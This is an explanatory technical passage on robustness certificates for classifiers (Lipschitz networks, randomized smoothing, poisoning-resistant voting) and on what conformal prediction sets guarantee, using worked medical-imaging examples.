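For a deep network, we usually can't prove that a label is correct. We can often prove a weaker claim, that the label would stay the same if the input were slightly different. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate, and its certified radius is the distance within which no change to the input can change the label. The proof concerns only the classifier, so it needs no assumption about the true rule, but it also can't show that the label is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on one type of certificate, makes this point. If a network confidently mislabels an input, the certificate only guarantees that the network gives the same wrong label to every input within the certified radius.

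Researchers developed these certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Many defences stopped the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones. A certificate covers every alteration up to the certified radius, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### From a score to a radius

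Suppose a classifier computes a single score *f*(*x*) and answers "ill" if the score is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. Suppose also that moving the input by a distance *d* never changes the score by more than *K* × *d*, for some fixed number *K*. This number is called a Lipschitz constant, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. The label can flip only if the score reaches zero, so the input has to move by at least

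radius = |*f*(*x*)| / *K*.

A score of 0.8 and a constant of 2 give a radius of 0.4.

In the blood test from the previous section, the ordinary classifier had its cutoff at 3.85. If its score is twice the difference between the patient's value and 3.85, the constant is 2. A patient with a value of 4.25 has a score of 0.8. Her radius is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which is her distance from the classifier's cutoff. But the training data show only that the true cutoff is above 3.1 and at most 4.6. If it is 4.5, she is healthy, and the classifier's label is wrong even though its certificate is valid.

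Doubling all of a network's raw values, which inflates its softmax scores, does not affect the radius, because the Lipschitz constant doubles as well.

With more than two labels, the network computes one value per label and predicts the label with the highest value. The margin is the difference between the highest value and the second highest. If the list of values moves by a distance *D*, the margin can shrink by at most √2 × *D*, which happens when the highest value falls and the second highest rises by the same amount. The radius is therefore the margin divided by (√2 × *K*).

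Distance here usually means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates whose radius is instead a number of edits to the input.

### Keeping the constant small

The formula is useful only if we know a small value of *K*. A network is a chain of layers, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid constant for the whole network. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and a score of 0.8 would give a radius of less than one millionth. The network's real sensitivity is probably much lower, because the changes that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. But calculating that sensitivity exactly is impractical for large networks.

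The usual solution is to build the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network, however deep it is, which is why such networks are called 1-Lipschitz. Designers also try to avoid layers that shrink distances. The constant of 1 would still be valid, but it would overstate the network's sensitivity and make the certified radii smaller than necessary. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve every distance.

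Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal. Some methods penalise departures from orthogonality, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others train unrestricted numbers and convert them into an orthogonal matrix with a fixed formula. To train *LipNeXt*, the largest network of this type so far, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update each matrix directly to another orthogonal matrix. They approximate each step to save computation, and at regular intervals they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. Their network passes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifts, which also preserve distances. The attention layers in most language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, so they need substantial changes before this method can apply.

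A 1-Lipschitz network also has to learn large margins, or its certified radii will be valid but close to zero. Without a known Lipschitz constant, a large margin is not evidence that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but its label changes within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

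These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program that issues the certificates rounds its numbers and may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the standard code for GloRo, a well-known method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but there were more adversarial examples within that radius than this percentage allows. A common way of calculating a layer's constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

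### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify predictions without restricting how the network is built. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced its standard form in 2019. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap so much that the vote shares can change only slightly.

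Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and repeat this for a small number of copies. The most common label among them becomes the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger batch of noisy copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
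3. From this count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the label's true vote share, using a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval from the first section.
4. If *p* is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise, return the label with a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share *p* of the values in a standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(*p*). With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A lower bound of 0.6 gives a radius of only about 0.13.

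This is the Lipschitz formula again. For any original network, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. We can use this function as the score because it is zero when the share is one half. Dividing the score, 2.33, by the Lipschitz constant, 1/0.5, gives the same 1.16.

The true vote share is unknown because nobody can try every possible noise pattern, so it is estimated with a lower bound that has a small probability of being wrong. With a failure probability of 0.1%, about 99,100 votes out of 100,000 are needed for a lower bound of 0.99. In at most one run in a thousand, the bound is higher than the true share, and the radius may then be too large. This probability is over the noise drawn for one input and does not depend on the training data or on which patients arrive. A hospital that certifies 10,000 films this way should expect up to ten bounds to be too high, without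 being able to tell which ones.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but hides details the network needs to classify the input correctly.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on the original image. The vote is accurate only if the network can label noisy images, which usually requires training on them. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, smoothing gave the right label without abstaining on 63.4% of test images with such training and 8.4% without it.

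### What networks can certify today

The standard measure of progress is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the predicted label is correct and provably does not change within a chosen radius. The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 categories. The accuracy for smoothing leaves out images on which the smoothed classifier abstained.

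| Method | Images | Accuracy without changes | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% at radius 0.14; 58.8% at 0.28; 43.3% at 0.42 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with extra computer-generated training images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, trained for a small radius | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
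| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, trained for a large radius | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| Smoothing by sampling, trained on noisy images | CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 51.8% at 0.25; 41.4% at 0.5; 21.8% at 1 |
| Smoothing by sampling, trained on noisy images | ImageNet | 56.5% | 52.7% at 0.25; 45.4% at 0.5; 34.6% at 1 |

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from being larger. Hu and colleagues found that theirs kept improving as they grew. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-category subset of ImageNet. More training data also helped in a CIFAR-10 measurement cited by Brau and colleagues, where each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

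At radius 1 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing still certifies more images than LipNeXt. But it takes about two minutes per image on a fast processor, while LipNeXt needs only one run of the network and has no sampling error. Some newer variants of smoothing have much higher reported figures. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, UCAN, which uses asymmetric noise, reaches 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on ImageNet at radius 1.

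Lin and colleagues report 75.2% and 46.5% at that radius for their own method, which takes a tenth of the time or less and doesn't require training on noisy images. It estimates from one run of the network how noise would affect the output, then samples simulated votes from this estimate instead of running the network on noisy copies. The lower bound therefore applies to the simulated votes. When the researchers counted the real votes of a network trained without noise, only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images passed at radius 0, whereas their method certified 85.4%. Both figures are supposed to describe votes under the same amount of noise. The gap suggests that the simulated votes differ greatly from the real ones, so the method's figures are not guarantees in the same sense as those in the table.

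All these radii are small in everyday terms. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.14 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels a screen can show. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range changes it by 0.55, which is more than the largest radius in the table's LipNeXt results for CIFAR-10.

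### Stable and wrong

Certified robust accuracy is an average over test inputs, like the test error. Researchers need the true labels to compute it, because they count only certified predictions that are correct. A doctor with a new film doesn't have the true label, so she can check whether the classifier's prediction is certified but not whether it is correct.

She would rather know how often certified labels are right, which the published figures only partly determine. The larger LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10 mislabels 7.3% of images. At radius 0.14, 81.7% of images are correct and certified, but any number of the mislabelled ones may be certified too. The share of certified labels that are right could therefore be anywhere from 81.7 out of 89.0, or about 92%, if all the mislabelled images are certified, to 100% if none are. For the ImageNet model at the same radius, the same calculation gives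 a lower limit of 49%.

The rule from the first section that labels everyone healthy is an extreme case. It gives the same answer for every input, so its certified robust accuracy is 99% at any radius, and even its wrong answers about ill patients have an unlimited certified radius.

Useful classifiers can also have valid certificates for wrong labels. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an image can be altered so that it still looks natural to people but gets a wrong label with a valid certificate. In one case, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The certificates were valid because every image within the certified radius of an altered image got the same wrong label, and the original images were outside that radius.

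The radius was not a reliable sign of error. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels, for instance 0.65 against 0.47 when σ was 0.5. On ImageNet, their average radius was about the same as that of natural images at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04). These were deliberate attacks, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary mistakes have large radii.

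### When stability is evidence of correctness

A certificate does rule out one cause of error. If someone has altered an image by less than the certified radius, the classifier would give the original image the same label, so the alteration cannot have caused a mistake.

We can turn this into a rule for abstaining. If an attacker changes an input's label by moving the input at most ε, the altered input lies within ε of the original, which has a different label. The altered input's certified radius therefore cannot be larger than ε. A classifier that abstains whenever the radius is ε or less will never issue a label that such an attacker has changed. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea.

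However, the classifier also rejects unaltered inputs with small radii. Zhang and colleagues use a local estimate of the constant for ordinary networks, where its true value is unknown. The guarantee then covers only the attacks for which the estimate is high enough. One of their detectors rejected 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images with ε at 0.5. Training the network on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

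A robustness certificate can also imply that a prediction is correct if we know something about the true labels. Suppose the classifier correctly labels an example within the certified radius of a new input, and the two have the same true label. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives both the same label, so its prediction for the new input is also correct.

The blood test shows why we need both conditions. The patient at 4.25 has a certified radius of 0.4, and a patient known to be ill is 0.35 away, at 4.6. The classifier labels both patients ill. But if the true cutoff is 4.5, the true label changes between them, and the patient at 4.25 is healthy. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it describes only where the classifier's label can change.

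The conclusion also depends mainly on the assumption about the true label. If we already know that the new patient has the same condition as the one at 4.6, we can conclude that she is ill without a classifier. The certificate is more useful when a hospital obtains it in advance, for a film whose diagnosis it has confirmed and the classifier gets right. The hospital then knows that the classifier will also be right about every later copy within the radius, provided that such small changes never affect the diagnosis. This is plausible for slight sensor noise. But different patients' films will rarely be that close, so for a new patient there is usually no confirmed film within the radius.

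### Changing the training data

The same kind of guarantee exists for changes to the training data. The certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to change before the label of a particular input changed. Balcan and colleagues' method from the previous section proves that the label is correct under a similar attack, but unlike a stability certificate, it requires realizability.

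Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) describe one such method in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. Levine and Feizi had introduced it earlier that year as Deep Partition Aggregation. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. Each example is assigned to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

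Suppose 180 of 250 classifiers vote "ill" and 70 vote "healthy". If 54 classifiers switched from "ill" to "healthy", "ill" would still win by 126 to 124, so an attacker cannot change the result by adding or removing up to 54 examples in total. Replacing an example can change two votes, because it removes one example and adds another, so the label is safe against 27 replacements. This guarantee does not depend on the patient's true condition, so if she is healthy, the wrong label is just as safe.

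Gao and colleagues define a certificate so that it must hold whether or not the predicted label is correct. They also consider a weaker definition that requires this only for correct labels. But a learner usually cannot tell which of its labels are correct, and the known methods already satisfy the stronger definition.

Each classifier in the vote learns from only a small part of the data, so more parts mean more protection but weaker classifiers. Gao and colleagues prove that enough data can overcome this tradeoff, as long as realizability holds and the number of examples the attacker can change grows more slowly than the training set. Suppose the attacker can change 1,000 out of a million examples and each part has about 32 examples. The attacker can then affect at most 2,000 of the roughly 31,000 parts, or about 6%. With 100 million examples and 10,000 changes, the parts can grow to 100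 examples each while the share the attacker can affect falls to at most 2%. If the attacker can instead change a fixed share of the training set, no learner can be robust in general, even for linear separators.

Gao and colleagues attacked several types of classifier trained on real data and found that those with low test error, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable than simpler ones. They suggest this is because flexible models fit individual examples more closely, which makes a particular prediction easier to change.

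### Changing the model's probabilities

Even without tampering, a classifier may have learned from too little data or from the wrong population. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) propose a measure of stability against this kind of error. They calculate how wrong the model could be before the label changed, rather than estimating how wrong it is.

Their method is for generative classifiers, which estimate how common each combination of features and label is in the population. Suppose a classifier estimates that 12% of all patients have a certain set of symptoms and are ill, and that 2% have the same symptoms and are healthy. It labels a patient with these symptoms as ill. Now replace a share ε of the estimated population with any other patients. The worst case for the label is that all the new patients have these symptoms and are healthy. The label stays "ill"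 as long as

(1 − ε) × 0.12 > (1 − ε) × 0.02 + ε.

The label can change once ε reaches *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the difference between the two original shares. Here *d* is 0.10, so this threshold is about 9%.

For a rarer set of symptoms, the two shares might be 0.12% and 0.02%. The classifier gives a probability of about 86% that the patient is ill in both cases, but here the difference between the shares is only 0.001, and replacing 0.1% of the population could change the label. The measure can therefore distinguish two predictions with the same score when one concerns a much rarer type of patient.

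Under an additional assumption, this measure is also evidence that the prediction is correct. If replacing less than the calculated share of the model would make it match the real population, the predicted label is the most common one among patients with these symptoms, though an individual patient may still be an exception. Nobody knows how far the real population is from the model, which is why Detavernier and De Bock avoid estimating that distance.

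They also define a local version for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models that treat the features as independent once the label is known. This version separately changes the estimated frequency of each label and of each feature given a label. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) extends it to a more complex type of generative model. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (De Bock and Lassance, 2026) proposes a measure for classifiers that directly estimate the probability of each label.

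These measures are mainly used to rank predictions from least to most reliable. Detavernier and De Bock first tested them on artificial data, with small training sets drawn from a shifted distribution. The robustness measures continued to work well, while standard measures of uncertainty got worse. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), they used 14 benchmark tasks, withholding the least reliable predictions one by one and averaging the accuracy of the rest over all stages. The local robustness measure did better on six tasks, and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels, did better on eight. A ranking that combined the two was the best or close to it on most tasks. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for the local measure, which ranked predictions best in most of the paper's standard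 tests.

The version that replaces part of the whole population did worse in both comparisons. On a task based on heart scans, its accuracy averaged 57%, compared with 95% for entropy.

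## What does a conformal prediction set promise about one input?

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the true label, whereas a robustness certificate concerns only the classifier and can hold for a wrong label. Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or enlarged heart", and guarantees that these sets contain the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, called marginal coverage. The guarantee holds for any classifier and does not need realizability, but a poor classifier gets larger sets. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s.

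### Exchangeability and nonconformity scores

The method needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier. It assumes that these examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. If a hospital shuffles its archive and takes 100 films from the top, the draws are dependent because each film taken changes what is left, but every order of those 100 films is still equally likely. The assumption fails if the hospital calibrated before it bought a new X-ray machine, or if the calibration set has thirty films from each patient and the new film comes from someone else.

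The method also needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input. A common choice is 1 minus the label's softmax score. If the network gives "pneumonia" a softmax score of 0.7, that label's nonconformity score is 0.3. The guarantee holds even if 0.7 is not an accurate probability, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that even random scores would give valid sets. Each set would then be a random selection of about 90% of all labels, which is useless.

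### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration films and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on other films, and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the 99 calibration films, compute the nonconformity score of its true label.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. In general, for *n* examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
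4. For a new film, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the set includes every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15. If the network gives a film 0.70 for "normal", 0.20 for "pneumonia", 0.07 for "enlarged heart" and 0.03 for "collapsed lung", the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia". If it gives another film 0.95 for "normal", the set contains only that label.

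This works because of how the unknown score of the new film's true label ranks alongside the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 films are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. The probability of this is 90/100. Ties can only raise it.

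The *n* + 1 in the formula accounts for the new film. With 100 calibration films, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or about 89.1%, so the method uses the 91st. With fewer than nine films, the required position is past the end of the list, and the method returns every label.

### One calibration set for many patients

The 90% is a probability over everything random in the procedure, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) stress in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. That includes the calibration examples as well as the new case. Checking it by experiment would mean drawing 99 calibration films, computing the threshold, drawing one new patient, and repeating all of this many times. But a hospital usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of patients. Its coverage over those patients depends on which 99 films it drew.

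If the examples are independent and there are no ties, the coverage for a fixed calibration set follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution, which is the distribution of the 90th smallest of 99 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets therefore give a coverage below 90%, and about 6% give a coverage below 85%. A hospital with such a calibration set will have too many misses until it recalibrates. It would need more labelled films to discover the problem, because the prediction sets do not reveal it.

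A larger calibration set reduces this risk. With 999 films, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 0.01. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically keeps the coverage between 88% and 92%.

The hospital can also choose a stricter target by using the 95th smallest of its 99 scores as the threshold. Coverage then falls below 90% for only about 2.5% of calibration sets. Average coverage rises to 95%, but the prediction sets are larger. This guarantee has the same form as a PAC bound, with one probability over the hospital's calibration data and another over its future patients.

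### The critique from medicine

In December 2025, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues published *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They object to the common argument that conformal prediction suits medical uses with little labelled data because its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it describes a clinic that recalibrates with fresh data before each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible. A clinic that calibrates once with a few examples may trust its prediction sets too much, and patients may be misdiagnosed or treated late as a result.

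One test of this used microscope images of colon tissue, which a classifier had to sort into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. For one image of normal tissue, the classifier returned the set "normal colon mucosa or cancer-associated stroma". Averaged over many calibration sets, coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory requires. But with only 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this no longer happened.

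These results are not specific to colon tissue. With ten examples, the threshold is the largest score, so coverage is below 85% if all ten scores fall among the lowest 85% of scores in the population. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 examples, a similar calculation gives a probability of about 1.5% that coverage is below 85%.

Kladny and colleagues still consider conformal prediction valuable when the calibration set is large enough. They recommend relying on guarantees for a fixed calibration set, and they call for methods that give useful guarantees with limited data. They also want reporting standards so that clinicians and regulators know what to expect from a system in use. Their criticism does not generally apply to related methods, such as PAC confidence sets, that bound the risk of an unlucky draw of the calibration set.

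Fixed-set guarantees need very large calibration sets to be useful if one keeps the usual threshold and wants coverage close to 90%. With a stricter threshold, 29 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. However, the threshold is then the highest of the 29 scores, so the prediction sets may be too large to help a doctor.

### Full conformal prediction

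Split conformal prediction also cannot use the calibration examples to train the classifier. If it did, their scores would usually be lower than a new film's, and the rank argument would fail. Full conformal prediction can train on all the examples because it includes the new film in the training data too.

The true label of the new film is unknown, so the method tries every label in turn. Suppose the hospital has 99 labelled films. To test "pneumonia", the method gives the new film that label, adds it to the 99, trains a classifier on all 100, and computes a score for each film. If the new film has one of the ten highest scores, the method rejects "pneumonia". Otherwise, it puts the label in the set. It then trains another classifier to test "normal", and does the same for any remaining labels.

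When the method tries the true label, the new film plays the same part in training as the other 99. As long as the training procedure ignores the order of the examples, the 100 scores are exchangeable, and the prediction set includes the true label with probability at least 90%. The runs with false labels affect only the size of the set. Tibshirani and colleagues describe each run as a statistical test of whether the 100 films, with the new one given the trial label, could be exchangeable. The prediction set contains the labels that the test does not reject.

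Full conformal prediction has no general guarantee for a fixed dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score as a counterexample. With this score, a 90% coverage target and enough data, close to one dataset in ten produces prediction sets that miss the true label of every future case. The score is highly artificial, and they expect that common scores may behave much better.

Until recently, this method required too much computation for large image tasks. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, each new image would require training 1,000 classifiers. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, reduced the computation in two ways. Instead of retraining a whole network, they train only a simple classifier on the output of CLIP, a model that can compare an image with a written description of each label. They update this classifier for each trial label rather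 than fitting it again. They also use CLIP's scores to discard unlikely labels first, with a permitted miss rate of 0.5%, and then run the full method on the remaining labels with a permitted miss rate of 9.5%. Together, the two stages miss the true label at most 10% of the time.

They estimate that one ImageNet image would take about 500 seconds with ordinary training of the simple classifier. The fast updates reduce this to about 0.33 seconds, and discarding unlikely labels reduces it to about 0.03 seconds. The table gives their results for a 90% target, averaged over 11 datasets. The calibration data contained an average of 16 images per label, and they repeated each experiment with 50 random draws.

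| Method | Average coverage | Draws with coverage of at least 89.5% | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% |
| Full, all labels | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Full, after discarding unlikely labels | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% |

The full method gives smaller sets than the split method for typical images but larger ones for difficult images, so the mean size is about the same. Its coverage also varies less from one draw to the next. For a 95% target, the version that discards unlikely labels reached at least 94.5% coverage in 88.7% of draws, while the split method did so in 79.5%.

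However, the fast updates only approximate full retraining, so Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold for the system they tested. They found negligible differences between the approximate and exact versions. Coverage was slightly below the target when they had only four times as many images as labels.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Even if a hospital knew its coverage was exactly 90%, this would be an average over its patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which the prediction sets always contain the true label for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and never contain it for group B, which makes up the other 10%. The overall coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the prediction set is wrong for everyone in group B.

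As with the test error, more data would not remove such differences between groups, but the choice of score can make them smaller. The simple score, 1 minus the softmax score, tends to give too little coverage for hard groups and too much for easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets instead score each label by adding its softmax score to those of all labels ranked above it. For the film with softmax scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the sums are 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1. This method usually gives larger sets for hard inputs, but it does not guarantee 90% coverage for each of them. A doctor would want conditional coverage for her patient's film, but without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that for every input unless its sets are too large to be useful.

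### Sets with one label or none

The 90% coverage is an average over sets of all sizes, and large sets are more likely to contain the true label. So if the set for a film contains only "pneumonia", we can't conclude that the patient has pneumonia with a probability of 90%.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "healthy" and "ill", and 500 of 1,000 films get a set with both labels. Those sets always contain the true label, so if the overall coverage is 90%, all 100 misses are among the other 500 films. If each of those films gets a single label, only 400 of the 500 labels (80%) are right.

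Similarly, the published averages for the image classifiers do not establish how often single-label sets are right. With the full method after discarding unlikely labels, 68.1% of sets had one label, and 9.3% of all sets missed the true label. If all the misses were in single-label sets, only about 86% of those sets contained the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using labelled data to check coverage separately for each set size. Conformal prediction alone does not control the error rate of single-label answers. Controlling it requires a selective rule designed for that purpose.

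A prediction set can also be empty, when no label scores below the threshold. This is common when the classifier is more accurate than the target requires. The hospital's classifier for enlarged hearts is right on 99% of films, so if every set contained the classifier's top label, coverage would be at least 99%. With a 90% target and no ties, coverage averages 90%, so at least 9% of the sets must leave out the top label. With the simple score, those sets are empty.

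A prediction set is empty when every label fits the film worse than the true label fits most calibration films. An empty set always misses the true label, but one of the labels may still be correct. The film may be strange, such as a picture of a hand, or the classifier may be only slightly less confident than usual. If the threshold is 0.02, a label needs a softmax score of at least 0.98, so a film with 0.97 for "normal" gets an empty set even though "normal" is probably right.

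The hospital can replace each empty set with the preferred label, which cannot lower the coverage. The adaptive sets that Angelopoulos and Bates describe always contain at least one label for this reason. But a doctor then can't tell the films that would have had an empty set from those with an ordinary one-label set.

### When the new cases are different

The rank argument fails if the new cases come from a different population. Suppose 10% of a hospital's films are hard to read, and coverage is 98% on the easy films and 18% on the hard ones, for an average of 90%. If a second hospital uses the same classifier and threshold, but half of its films are hard, its coverage is 58%.

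Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for some shifts. If the second hospital knows that hard films are five times as common there, it can give the hard calibration films more weight when it computes the threshold. It also has to assume that films of each kind have the same relationship to the diagnosis at both hospitals.

Small deliberate changes to the input can be even more harmful. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that attacking a CIFAR-10 image classifier with very small changes reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets to nearly zero. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by using the kind of certificate described in the previous section to bound how much an attacker could have changed each label's score. It then includes every label that might have been in the set for the original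 image. If that set contained the true label, the new one must contain it too, so the coverage is still at least 90%.

Their version, called BinCP, uses randomized smoothing. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most 0.25. Using 99 unaltered calibration images, the method finds the highest softmax cutoff that the true label reaches in at least 60% of noisy copies, for at least 90 of the images. By the rank argument, the true label of a new, unaltered image also passes this test with a probability of at least 90%. The attack can reduce a share of 60% to no less than

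Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 0.25/0.5) ≈ 40%.

The method therefore includes every label that reaches the cutoff in at least 40% of the noisy copies. This calculation is the same for every image, so the method does it only once, whereas earlier methods needed at least one certificate for each calibration or test image.

Robustness makes the sets larger. In an illustration by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, the set "airplane or car" grows to "airplane, car or cat". The sets can grow much more once the method allows for sampling error in the estimated shares. The first robust method ignored this error, and when other researchers corrected for it, the sets contained every label. With 2,000 noisy copies per image and a 90% target, the best method before BinCP still returned all 1,000 labels on ImageNet. BinCP gives smaller sets, and on CIFAR-10 it needs only about 150 copies per image. For changes of up to 0.02,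 its sets are half as large as those of a method that analyses the network's weights directly.

The robust guarantee is still an average over calibration sets and inputs, and it assumes that the original images are exchangeable with the calibration images. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that robustness to small changes in the input is not yet linked to robustness under distribution shift. In the two-hospital example, nobody altered any films, so a certified radius would not restore coverage at the second hospital.

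## Can coverage be guaranteed for every input rather than on average?

Marginal coverage can hold even when the prediction sets for some group of patients are always wrong. A patient would therefore prefer conditional coverage, which means that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90% for people with exactly her measurements. This probability is over the calibration data and the true label, but no longer over which patient arrives.

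No useful method can guarantee coverage for every X-ray film without further assumptions. Weaker guarantees are possible for groups of patients, and we can measure how uneven a method's coverage is.

### Why the guarantee is impossible

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted an argument of Lei and Wasserman to prove a limit on guaranteeing coverage for every input. If a method uses a finite number of labelled examples and guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its prediction set must include each possible label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

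With ten labels, each included in the set with probability at least 0.9, the expected size of the set is at least nine. Vovk's general formula gives the same bound by multiplying the coverage level by the number of labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the bound is 900. The sets have to be this large on average even when the classifier is excellent and the films are easy to classify.

To see why, suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled films and leaves out "pneumonia" with 15% probability for every film in some region.

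1. Choose a part of this region so small that only one film in ten million falls there. This is possible because no single film has a positive probability. The chance that any of the 1,000 labelled films falls there is at most 0.01%.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every film in this small part shows pneumonia.
3. Samples from the two populations differ only if they include a film from this part. So in the second population, the method still leaves out "pneumonia" there with a probability of at least 14.99%.
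4. But "pneumonia" is always the right label there, so coverage is at most 85.01%. The method does not guarantee 90% for every distribution.

The same argument works for any other label and any probability above 10%.

In August 2026, Tibshirani and colleagues gave a shorter proof based on hypothesis testing. They require coverage at every input that can occur, so they only have to change the label of one film, which a random sample will almost surely not contain. If this film's label is equally likely to be any of the ten, the probability that the prediction set contains the label is the set's expected size divided by ten. This probability must be at least 90%, so the expected size is at least nine. In hypothesis-testing terms, a random label at this film is one of the cases that the test behind the prediction set may reject at most 10% of the time.

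They also show that the minimum average set size is exactly nine labels. A method that returns all ten labels with 90% probability, and an empty set otherwise, has 90% coverage for every input. Its sets contain nine labels on average and give the doctor no information.

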